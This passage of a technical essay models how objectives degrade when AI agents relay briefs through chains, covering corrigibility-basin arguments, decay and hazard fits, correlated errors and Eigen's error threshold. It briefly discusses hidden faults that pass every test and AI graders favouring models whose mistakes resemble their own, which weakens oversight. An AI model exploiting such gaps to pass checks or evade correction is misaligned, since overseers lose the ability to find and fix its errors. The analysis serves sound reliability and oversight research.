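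Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, objects that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted. People can hold mistaken values, avoid arguments against them, or misjudge dangerous new situations. A corrigible AI system would then converge on the distorted preferences, as a chain converges on a shared misreading. Calling the result safe assumes that people's mistaken values also tend to correct themselves. But if they do, Dai argues, other approaches, including AI systems that learn human values directly, could benefit too, and corrigibility would lose some of its claimed advantage.

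One reply to Dai suggests that the basin may be broad in some directions and narrow in others. The recursion would then need a separate λ for each kind of deviation, and error would keep growing along the chain if any λ were above 1.

Jeremy Gillen (2025) more directly challenges the idea that λ is below 1 in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Correction depends on people noticing errors, and Gillen expects them to fix the visible ones quickly and then run out of evidence while serious ones remain. He compares this to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Passing every lake test isn't enough to justify that promise, so the builder also needs a theory of how the ocean differs. With current AI systems, training against a visible fault may remove the symptom and leave its cause.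 Asking the system for help does little good if it can't predict its own behaviour in new conditions either.

This amounts to splitting the bias into a part that checks can detect and a part they can't. If checks miss 10% of the director's bias of 0.2, the hidden part grows by 0.02 per layer without limit. After 100 layers it reaches 2.0, equal to the ceiling at w = 0.1.

Gillen accepts that better tools for inspecting AI systems would improve the odds, but considers this iterative path almost certain to fail. Gillen bases that estimate on imagining faults that would pass every test, and admits that this method could overstate the risk. The objection is strongest where each layer is a new AI system that the previous one helped to build. When agents instead pass briefs down a chain, anyone can reread the original text, so fewer errors should stay hidden. A developer can estimate r by planting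 known errors in briefs and measuring how much of the deviation the checkers remove, but the estimate covers only the kinds of error the developer planted.

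## Fitting the models to measured chains

Finding out which of these models describes a real chain requires measuring more than the final brief, because several models predict the same result at a single depth. For example, a steady loss of 5% per layer and a single loss of 23% at the first layer both leave 77% of the items after five layers. After ten layers, the steady loss leaves 60%, while the single loss still leaves 77%.

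### A procedure for telling the models apart

To fit the models, an experimenter first lists the items in the original objective and chooses a scale for signed deviation, such as the director's balance between savings and service. The experimenter then runs the same brief through many separate chains, say 50 chains of ten layers, saves every intermediate brief, and scores each one for its surviving items and its deviation. The original needs a score too, because a scorer that finds only 19 of the 20 items in the director's order will make the first layer look worse than it is.

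If every layer loses the same share of the items it receives, then ln s(n) = n·ln f, and a plot of the logarithm of the surviving share against depth is a straight line with slope ln f, which is −0.051 for f = 0.95. If the plot flattens with depth, later layers are losing a smaller share than earlier ones, and if it bends downwards, they are losing a larger share.

For the deviation, one can plot the mean and variance across the chains at each layer. When layers pass on all the deviation they inherit (λ = 1), both grow linearly, the mean by b per layer and the variance by σ². The director's variance at the tenth layer would then be ten times the variance at the first, but only 2.7 times if λ were 0.8. Fifty chains are enough to detect the director's bias, since the mean deviation after ten layers is 2.0 with a standard error of about 0.45.

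The best estimate of λ comes from a second set of chains that starts with a different brief. Both sets have the same bias, so subtracting one average from the other removes it. The remaining gap D shrinks by a factor of λ at each layer, which gives

λ = (D(n) / D(0))^(1/n)

If the two briefs start 4 units apart and the gap is 1.31 after five layers, then λ is 0.8. With 50 chains in each set, the 95% interval would run from about 0.70 to 0.86.

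Chains can converge because they share a default or because they re-anchor to the original objective. These explanations can be separated by giving chains two different original objectives and letting every layer read its own chain's original. Chains that re-anchor stay apart because they return to different originals, whereas a shared default still pulls them together.

| Model | Signature in the measurements | Assumption about the relay |
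|---|---|---|
| Fixed share lost | log of the surviving share falls in a straight line | layers see only the last brief, and all items are equally fragile |
| Mixed items | log of the total share flattens, but each item's own line is straight | as above, except that some items are more fragile |
| Random noise | mean deviation stays near zero, variance grows in a straight line | misreadings are independent and nothing corrects them |
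| Steady bias | mean deviation grows in a straight line | every layer errs in the same direction and nothing corrects it |
| Repair towards a default | mean and variance level off, chains with different originals converge | layers fill gaps from shared expectations |
| Re-anchoring | mean and variance level off, chains with different originals stay apart | every layer reads the original and gives it weight |
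| Growing error | gap between two starting briefs widens, or log share bends downwards | layers exaggerate what they inherit, or garbled briefs are harder to restate |

A chain can match several rows at once, because some items may disappear while the rest of the brief drifts.

### Round-trip editing in DELEGATE-52

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* provides scores at many depths, but it tests editing documents, not restating briefs. Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research gave 19 language models real documents from 52 professional domains, with pairs of instructions, the second of which reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by expense type, and a fresh session then merges the files back into one, in date order.

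A model that makes no mistakes recovers the original document, so the experimenters can measure the damage without knowing what the intermediate version should look like. A program written for each domain compares the contents of the original and recovered documents. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it. The main test consists of ten such round trips, or 20 interactions.

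If every round trip preserved the same share of the document, the final score would be the first round trip's score raised to the tenth power. The measured scores are higher for all 19 models, including these six:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Prediction for 20 from constant loss | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
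| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 0.04% | 14.7% |

In a longer test, GPT 5.4 still scored 58.7% after 100 interactions, whereas a constant loss rate would have left about 5%. The losses slowed but didn't stop. Scores after the first round trip also predicted the final ranking of models poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level at that point but finished 16 points apart. An engineer who tests only a single handoff could wrongly conclude that two agents will perform about equally well over a longer chain.

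### Why the documents decay more slowly than predicted

A mixture of durable and fragile documents could explain the whole gap. Suppose that 30% of the documents lose 19% of their content per round trip and the others lose nothing. The average score would be 94.3% after one round trip, matching GPT 5.4, and about 74% after ten. Real documents don't divide this neatly, but they differ greatly. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code almost without loss, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached a final score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains.

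The pattern of large errors also suggests a mixture. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if the score drops by at least 10 points, and these failures account for at least 80% of the total damage in every model. In 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs, the first round trip was a critical failure. If every later round trip had carried the same risk, 78% of runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 55.2% did. The smooth average curve therefore combines many runs in which the document stayed nearly intact with others that lost a large part of it in one step.

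Reusing editing tasks probably slowed the losses too. Most documents came with fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier tasks. When the experimenters repeated a single task throughout, GPT 5.4 finished at about 87%, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. Gemini's curve fits this explanation, since it was within two points of the constant-loss prediction after six round trips and most of the final nine-point gap opened in the last four. A relay that restates a brief also repeats the same operation at every layer, so its losses might slow as they did in the single-task chains.

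A floor in the measure explains little of the result for the best models. Even a badly damaged document shares something with the original, so its score stays above zero, and the weakest model, GPT 5 Nano, levelled off at 10%. Allowing for a floor of 10% raises the prediction for GPT 5.4 only from 56% to 57%, but a floor would account for most of GPT 4o's final score.

Repair is harder to test. Each session sees only the current document, so a model could restore lost content only by guessing. Laban and colleagues assume that later edits rarely cancel earlier mistakes by chance. This assumption could be tested by planting known errors in documents and counting how many disappear in the next round trip.

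Laban and colleagues list other limits of the method. They can't tell which half of a round trip caused an error, and a poor first edit can score well if it is easy to undo. The tasks have to be reversible, and the model gets no feedback between edits. An AI judge also found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, which may make the scores too high. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce such damage through verification and specialised tools.

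The absolute scores are also dated. The newest GPT model in the test came out in March 2026, and final scores within the GPT family had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before that. Someone fitting a current chain should reuse the method of comparing curves but measure the loss rate again.

### Constant and falling hazards in sequential work

The other large body of evidence concerns single agents carrying out long tasks. In these studies, the *hazard* is the chance that an agent fails at the next step, given that it has not failed so far. In the formula fⁿ, an item's hazard is 1 − f at every layer.

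Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard roughly explains how agents' success falls on longer tasks. The data covered 170 tasks and came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Task length was defined as the time a person needs. Under a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should then be about 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes to 59 minutes).

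Ord's explanation is that a long task contains many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole. A footnote adds that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hazard will appear to fall in the average curve, even though it is constant within each task. The same happens when a brief mixes fragile items with sturdier ones, because the fragile items are lost first.

In 2026, Ord changed his view and concluded that agents' hazards decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curve can't support this conclusion. Among the curves that METR and others usually fit, a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce any that seems to show a falling hazard, and so can a mixture of tasks whose hazards rise.

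Running each task more than once helps separate these possibilities. If every task has its own constant hazard, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the hazard rises within a task, the chance of two successes equals the chance of one success at a task less than twice as long. For the median frontier model in METR's data, that equivalent task was about 1.3 times as long as the original in one data release and 1.4 times as long in the other.

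Zhao found no significant evidence of a falling hazard, and the results for all five frontier models in the first release pointed to a rising one. Results from the second release were less consistent and depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The conclusion also requires that repeated runs fail independently and that longer tasks are like shorter ones continued for more time. If tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people, the data would look the same even if no errors built up.

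The same test works for a relay and is simpler there. An item with fidelity f survives n layers in both of two chains with probability fⁿ·fⁿ = f²ⁿ, which is also its chance of surviving 2n layers in one chain. Averaged over all the items, the two probabilities are still equal, however much the items differ in fidelity. In the earlier mixed brief, with fidelities of 0.99 for results and 0.91 for conduct, about 65% of the items survive five layers in both of two chains, and the same share survives ten layers in one.

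Suppose instead that every item has a 20% chance of disappearing at the first layer and is safe afterwards. Then 64% of items survive both five-layer chains, but 80% survive a single ten-layer chain. The comparison therefore distinguishes a mixture of items with different loss rates from a loss rate that falls with depth. A relay also avoids the doubt about task length, because every ten-layer chain contains its own first five layers.

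### The two-rate alternative

Long pieces of writing by language models often stay coherent, which is hard to explain if every word carries the same risk. A 1% chance of error per token (a word or part of a word) would leave only 37% of 100-token outputs free of errors. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, suggest that only a small share of tokens, about 5% to 10%, depends on distant context. With k such key tokens among n, their formula is

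P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non the much lower rate for the rest.

The predicted decay depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the output length, n. If key tokens always make up 9% of the output, the decay is still exponential, only slower. If k grows more slowly than n, the decay is no longer exponential, and if k reaches a maximum, reliability levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues use other researchers' findings to argue that k grows slowly, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

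The distinction between key and ordinary content is useful for a relay, but the levelling off doesn't apply there. A long document may need to establish its key facts only once, whereas a chain of briefs has to copy the rule on refunds at every layer. The number of chances to lose the rule therefore grows in proportion to depth.

### Studies that find faster decline

Mixtures of constant hazards can only make a curve flatter than an exponential, never steeper. A steeper decline is therefore better evidence that the error rate changes. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found one in tasks that repeat a simple operation, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. The models had no tools, and one wrong letter counted as failure. A constant error rate fitted none of the 19 combinations of model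 and task. Hou and colleagues describe the results with

P(all correct) = exp(−β₀·N·α^(N−1))

where N is the length of the output, β₀ the initial error rate per position, and α the factor by which that rate grows with each extra position. Small growth has a large effect. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.03, the chance of a perfect answer is 99% at 10 positions, 81% at 50 and 15% at 100. A constant rate would give 90% at 100.

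Other steep curves fit the data about equally well, so the formula is mainly a convenient summary. Because the experiment compares outputs of different total lengths, it also can't show whether later positions are more error-prone or whether a longer task makes every position harder from the start.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also report a faster-than-exponential decline, based on 23,392 runs of ten open-weight models on practical tasks. Their evidence is less convincing. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, but was 52.1% on very long ones. Their constant-hazard prediction also assumes that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones, although they define short tasks as taking a person up to 5 minutes and medium ones as taking 5 to 30.

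The fit depends on how much longer medium tasks are assumed to be than short ones. Mistral Nemo succeeded at 53.5% of short tasks and 12.1% of medium ones. The model predicts 28.6% success on medium tasks if they are twice as long as short ones, and about 4% if they are five times as long. The measured decline is therefore faster than the first prediction and slower than the second. Human time was also a poor measure of the agents' work, because some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls.

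*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports an accelerating hazard and advises developers to plan for a lower success rate than the exponential estimate. But its own projections decline slowly, from 42% success at eight steps to 24% at 100, supposedly from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. Compounding 0.61 over eight steps gives only 2%. The slow decline could instead come from averaging separate curves for reliable and unreliable systems.

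### Separate rates for error, recovery and failure

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. Hou and colleagues required every position to be right, while the DELEGATE-52 scores reflect how much of a document remains intact and are averaged over very different documents. In METR's tasks, an agent can correct a mistake before it finishes. The studies also measure length in different units (output positions, round trips or human minutes), which don't necessarily increase proportionally.

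Recovery accounts for another part. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has probability q of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

In their illustration, q is 0.03 and b is 0.05. Without recovery (r = 0), about 10% of runs have avoided permanent failure after 100 steps. With r at 0.25, about 60% have avoided it, even though new errors are just as frequent.

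In this model, a clean run must become contaminated before it can fail, so the hazard rises and then levels off. Without recovery, the hazard in the illustration is about 1.1% after ten steps and 2.5% after 50, and it approaches 3%. A study of short runs would therefore find a rising hazard, while a study of long runs would find a nearly constant one. Averaging over tasks with different recovery rates could then make the hazard appear to fall.

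The same model, applied to the director's chain, shows that a one-layer test reveals little about a longer chain. Suppose each layer distorts 5% of the intact items, so the first layer still scores 95%. Each later layer restores a distorted item with probability r = 0.2 and loses it for good with probability 0.05. After ten layers, 79% of the items are intact, compared with 60% under constant loss. To estimate r, the scorer has to record which items are restored as well as which are distorted or lost.

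The three rates may change during a run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents made a mistake in 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step and 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. Hard tasks may explain part of this difference, since they produce more errors throughout. A correct next step is not the same as recovery, because 69.5% of the runs with a mistake never went on to solve the task. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), recovery also became less reliable as jobs grew. When agents had up to seven further checks in which to fix a failed goal, they succeeded in 87.9% of cases at one workload and 73.0% at a workload about 16 times larger.

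Wang and colleagues chose their rates for illustration and didn't fit them to data. In their own study, an AI annotator read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any run removed the error. These findings help explain failures, but they can't be used to estimate r, because the sample leaves out runs that recovered.

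Real chains of agents show some recovery when every agent can see the original request. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of up to three agents, in which each agent answered a question after seeing all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. This would correspond to a λ of about 0.8 per handoff if the score were approaching zero, but three points are too few to show where it would settle. Factual accuracy fell slightly in the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents removed unsupported material without making the answers more accurate.

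Where agents transform each other's work, an error can become harder to find at each handoff. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false claims in a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. A false figure turned into a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth, so a recovery rate measured at the first handoff would be too high for the last. When the same tools checked every handoff instead of only the end result, the share of errors that survived was 16.2% rather than 58.4%.

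## Allowing for the same AI system at every layer

The square-root law for noise and the formula fⁿ for surviving items both assume that layers err independently. That assumption is doubtful when one language model runs every layer, because the copies share the same training and tend to resolve an ambiguous phrase in the same way. Checkers that run on the same model will probably miss the same errors, as with the refund rule that every checker misread.

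In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model's mistakes on different questions are correlated. There was no detectable correlation when answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or a prompt with the same worked examples. Layers whose instructions contain the same sample briefs could also err together for a similar reason.

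### How correlated errors add up

Suppose each layer's misreading has variance σ², and any two layers' misreadings have correlation ρ, so that their product averages ρσ². The square of the sum of n misreadings contains n squares and n(n − 1) products of different misreadings. The variance of the sum is therefore nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², or

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 layers, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the variance of the total error is 20 × 2.9 = 58, which gives a typical deviation of 7.6, compared with 4.5 if the layers' errors were independent. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice between two layers, but it adds to the variance for each of the 190 pairs in a chain of 20.

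| Depth | Typical deviation, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 33.0 | 71.1 |

For large n, the typical deviation is close to n·σ√ρ, so it grows linearly with n. Each misreading can be treated as the sum of a part common to all layers, with variance ρσ², and a layer-specific part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The layer-specific parts partly cancel, while the common part repeats at every layer. With ρ = 0.1, the common part has a typical size of 0.32 per layer, which is larger than the director's known bias of 0.2. It contributes more than the layer-specific parts in chains longer than nine layers.

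Shared noise therefore acts as a bias of unknown sign. It may push one brief towards saving and the next towards service, so a standing instruction to lean in one direction can't remove it. Re-anchoring still keeps the random spread bounded, but the limit is higher. If every layer gives the original a weight of 0.2, a correlation of 0.1 raises the limit from 1.7 to 2.2.

An experimenter can estimate ρ by running chains from many different briefs and comparing the variance of the deviation at the tenth layer with the variance at the first. Independent errors give a ratio of 10, and a ratio of 19 implies ρ = 0.1. The briefs have to differ because repeated runs of one brief share the same misreading, which shifts their average but doesn't add to their spread. A contraction factor λ other than 1 also changes the ratio, so λ has to be measured separately.

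### Why correlation also leaves more chains free of error

Correlation can help on a different measure, the chance that no agent in the chain fails. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), models a chain that fails if any one agent fails. If the errors of the n agents are independent, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate of one agent. Maloyan notes that positively associated errors, which models of one family often make, either raise that chance or leave it unchanged.

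A simple mixture model gives an idea of the size of the effect. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) supposes that with probability ρ all the agents share one outcome, and otherwise they err independently. The chance that no layer fails is then

ρ(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)(1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent and each of 20 layers has a 5% chance of garbling the refund rule, 36% of chains have no failure. The share rises to 42% with ρ = 0.1 and to 65% with ρ = 0.5.

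*The Six Sigma Agent* applies the mixture to voting agents and concludes that eleven agents with a 5% error rate can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This contradicts its own formula, which implies that even at a correlation of 0.01, shared errors alone would make 500 decisions in a million wrong. The usual Six Sigma standard allows 3.4.

Correlation can be both harmful and helpful because it gathers the same average number of failures into fewer chains. Take two layers that each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, 9.5% of chains have one failure and 0.25% have two. If they always fail together, 5% of chains have two failures and the rest have none. The share of failure-free chains rises from 90.25% to 95%, but the variance of the number of failures doubles. Typical deviation depends heavily on the chains where many errors point the same way, whereas the failure-free probability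 doesn't depend on how badly the other chains go wrong.

With three or more layers, a positive correlation between failures in every pair doesn't guarantee more failure-free chains than independence would give, as Maloyan also points out. Suppose three layers each fail half the time, with no failures in 10% of chains, exactly one in 60% and three in 30%. The correlation is then 0.2 for every pair of layers, but only 10% of chains are failure-free, compared with 12.5% under independence.

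### Measured correlations between models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models with neither in common. Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

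Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that excludes the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They grouped 130 models by capability, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Newer models fit this trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across all six frontier models, the average was 0.42 for pairs from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models hardly changed the result. A frontier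 model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07.

Copies of one model have even more in common. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), agents running on Qwen-2.5-32B made errors in medical diagnosis that had a correlation of 0.69. Giving the agents different personas lowered the correlation to 0.65, and varying the temperature as well made no further difference. Telling one layer to act as a lawyer and the next as an accountant is therefore unlikely to make their errors independent.

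Forecasting errors, unlike multiple-choice errors, have a direction on a scale like the director's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the correlation comes from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

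The correlation between models also depends on the task and the material. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek models decide how prediction markets should resolve, and found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. It attributes them mainly to retrieved evidence that was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, which suggests that a vague brief would also produce correlation in a relay. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), correlations between the results of Claude, GPT and Gemini ranged from −0.45 on one task to 0.50 on another.

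These numbers are probably too high to use as ρ in a relay. The models were mostly answering the same question, whereas each layer of a relay restates a slightly different text, and earlier layers may already have resolved an ambiguity in it. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents in a chain or a debate often succeeded and failed together more than agents working separately. But in a chain, part of this correlation comes from inherited errors, which the recursion already includes through λ, so ρ should cover only the correlation between the layers' new errors.

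### Mixing vendors along the chain

Using models from different companies should lower ρ, though the company is a rough guide to which models make the same errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found average error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead measured similarity among 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. The least similar pairs shared about half as much failure as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance.

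Suppose pessimistically that, in a 20-layer chain, misreadings have a correlation of 0.69 between copies of one model and 0.42 between models from two vendors. If the vendors alternate, 90 of the 190 pairs of layers run on the same model, so the average correlation falls only to 0.55 and the typical deviation from 16.8 to 15.1. Alternating with a small open-weight model, at a correlation of 0.07, would reduce the typical deviation to 12.6. This assumes that the weaker model's misreadings are no larger than the stronger model's. If they are about 1.6 times as large, the whole gain disappears.

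Mixing can also add errors, because models differ in format, level of detail and what they leave implicit. In the two-vendor chain, extra noise that is independent at each handoff would cancel the gain from mixing if its typical size reached 1.6. If the mismatch is always in the same direction and the chain has no other bias, 0.37 per handoff is enough. In a five-layer chain, independent noise of 0.8 would cancel the gain.

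*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of switching models mid-conversation by having one model write the early turns and another write the last. On a test where instructions accumulate over the conversation, switching changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with the second model writing every turn. About a quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect. Many of these effects were positive, because a strong model's earlier turns gave a weaker one a good pattern to follow.

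Khraishi and colleagues suggest that shared conventions explain why switching between GPT-5 models had almost no effect on a reading-comprehension test. On their instruction test, however, GPT-5-nano gained 10.6 points when GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier turns, so the quality of those turns seems to matter at least as much as the vendor.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) supports this with results from coding agents, switching only between models from the same vendor. When a stronger model took over a weaker one's unfinished work with its full history, it recovered 47% of the quality gap between the two Claude models and 36% between the two GPT models. Removing the history but keeping the edited files raised these figures to 64% and 84%. A test of mixed vendors therefore needs a comparison with switches within one vendor, so that the effect of inheriting poor work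 is not mistaken for an effect of conventions.

The closest evidence from a relay comes from small, older models. When Mohamed and colleagues used a mix of Llama and Mistral to translate texts back and forth through Thai, the result was better than Mistral's alone and worse than Llama's, as expected from averaging a good layer and a bad one. Through French, the mixed chain did worse than either model alone, which suggests that mixing models itself added error.

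Teams that solve problems together have gained more from using different models. In *EULER* (2026), a system for mathematical research, agents were compared on the same budget. A single agent resolved 9.6 problems on average, a team running on one model resolved 11.1, and a team running on different models resolved 12.8. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) found that mixed teams did best throughout one set of results but only in part of another. These teams benefit because one agent can reject another's idea, which an ordinary layer in a relay doesn't do.

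### Using a different model for the checks

If a layer and its checker each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the checker will be wrong in 5% of the cases where the layer is wrong. That share rises to 45% if their errors have a correlation of 0.42, and to 71% if the correlation is 0.69. Goel and colleagues found a related problem when models graded other models' answers without an answer key. Even after allowing for accuracy, the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

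*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews by the model that had produced the work with reviews by other models. One review of each kind together found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The reviewers' findings still overlapped more than independent findings would have. A different model was much better at reviewing documents, scoring 42.1% against 24.5% on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, while the original model was slightly better on code. Briefs are documents, so this favours using a strong model from another vendor as the checker. Lightweight reviewers did poorly.

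Adding more models helps only up to a point. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. A misreading that every available model makes will pass any check by another model, so the director still has to decide a few cases personally.

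Whether to mix vendors across the layers depends on the measure used. If one garbled rule ruins the work, mixing can do harm even when it adds no errors at the handoffs, because it spreads failures over more chains. Under the mixture model, with 20 layers and a 5% failure rate, lowering the correlation from 0.69 to 0.55 reduces the share of chains with no failures from 77% to 68%. In that case it is better to run all the layers on the most reliable model and use another vendor's model only for the checks.

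## Estimating how long a specification survives copying

The director's order has had 20 items so far, but real specifications can be much longer, and a longer one gives every layer more to get wrong. The chemist Manfred Eigen studied a similar problem in the origin of life. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), he worked out how long a self-copying molecule can be before copying errors destroy the information it carries.

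### Eigen's error threshold

Eigen models a molecule as a sequence of L symbols. Copying preserves each symbol with probability q, independently of the others, so a copy is exact with probability q^L. The original sequence competes with its mutants for limited resources. In the simplest version of the model, all mutants reproduce at the same rate and the original reproduces s times as fast.

Let p be the original's share of the population. For every 1 − p copies that the mutants make, the originals make s·p, of which s·p·q^L are exact. The original's share in the next generation is therefore

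p′ = s·q^L·p / (s·p + 1 − p)

The share stops changing when the denominator equals s·q^L, which gives

p = (s·q^L − 1) / (s − 1)

This is positive only if q^L is greater than 1/s. Taking logarithms gives the longest sequence that can persist:

L < ln s / (−ln q) ≈ ln s / (1 − q)

The derivation ignores mutants that change back into the original, which are rare in long sequences. With s = 10, the limit is about 230 symbols for q = 0.99 and about 45 for q = 0.95. Raising the advantage s from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, because the limit depends on s only through its logarithm. Halving the error rate also doubles it.

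The original can be rare even below the limit. With q = 0.99 and s = 10, it makes up 30% of the population at 100 symbols and 4% at 200. Beyond the limit it disappears, although it still reproduces faster than any mutant. A finite population then drifts through the possible sequences, as *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* explains.

The limit also leads to Eigen's paradox, which *Hypercycle* describes. More accurate copying needs complex molecular machinery, but a sequence long enough to encode that machinery survives only if copying is already accurate. Delegation has a mild version of this problem, because every rule about how to write a careful brief is one more item for the next layer to copy.

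### Briefs without selection

In a plain relay, an intact brief has no advantage over a damaged one, so s = 1 and, since ln 1 = 0, no length is safe. A brief of L items with fidelity f survives n layers fully intact with probability f^(L·n), so doubling the length lowers this probability as much as doubling the number of layers. If the director's order grows to 50 items and the layers improve to a fidelity of 0.99, the whole brief survives one restatement 61% of the time and five restatements 8% of the time.

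The longest brief that survives n layers intact with probability P has

L = ln(1/P) / (−n·ln f)

| Fidelity per item | Longest brief with a 50% chance over 5 layers | Longest brief with a 90% chance over 5 layers | Eigen's limit with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 items | none | about 45 |
| 0.99 | 13 items | 2 items | about 230 |
| 0.999 | 138 items | 21 items | about 2,300 |

Eigen's limit would therefore be far too generous as a guide to the length of a brief.

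### What could play the part of selection

A test that rejects damaged drafts gives intact ones an advantage. Suppose each layer compares its draft with the brief it received and rewrites the draft until the test accepts it. If the test accepts every intact draft and a share a of the damaged ones, the accepted draft is intact with probability

f^L / (f^L + a·(1 − f^L))

Redrafting until a test passes is selection with s = 1/a, where a is the probability that the test passes a damaged draft. Suppose a specification has 50 items, each copied correctly with probability 0.99, and the test passes every intact draft and one damaged draft in ten. The probability that the specification survives intact is then 94% per layer and 73% over five layers, compared with 8% over five layers without the test. Each layer needs about 1.6 drafts on average.

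Even so, the test doesn't make any length safe. At 230 items, the length at which Eigen's original could barely persist, the accepted draft is intact only 52% of the time, and after five layers only 4% of the time. A population can lose many copies and still contain originals that keep reproducing, but a chain has a single brief, so once a damaged draft passes the test, the next layer can copy only the damaged version. Comparing drafts with the stored original objective avoids this problem.

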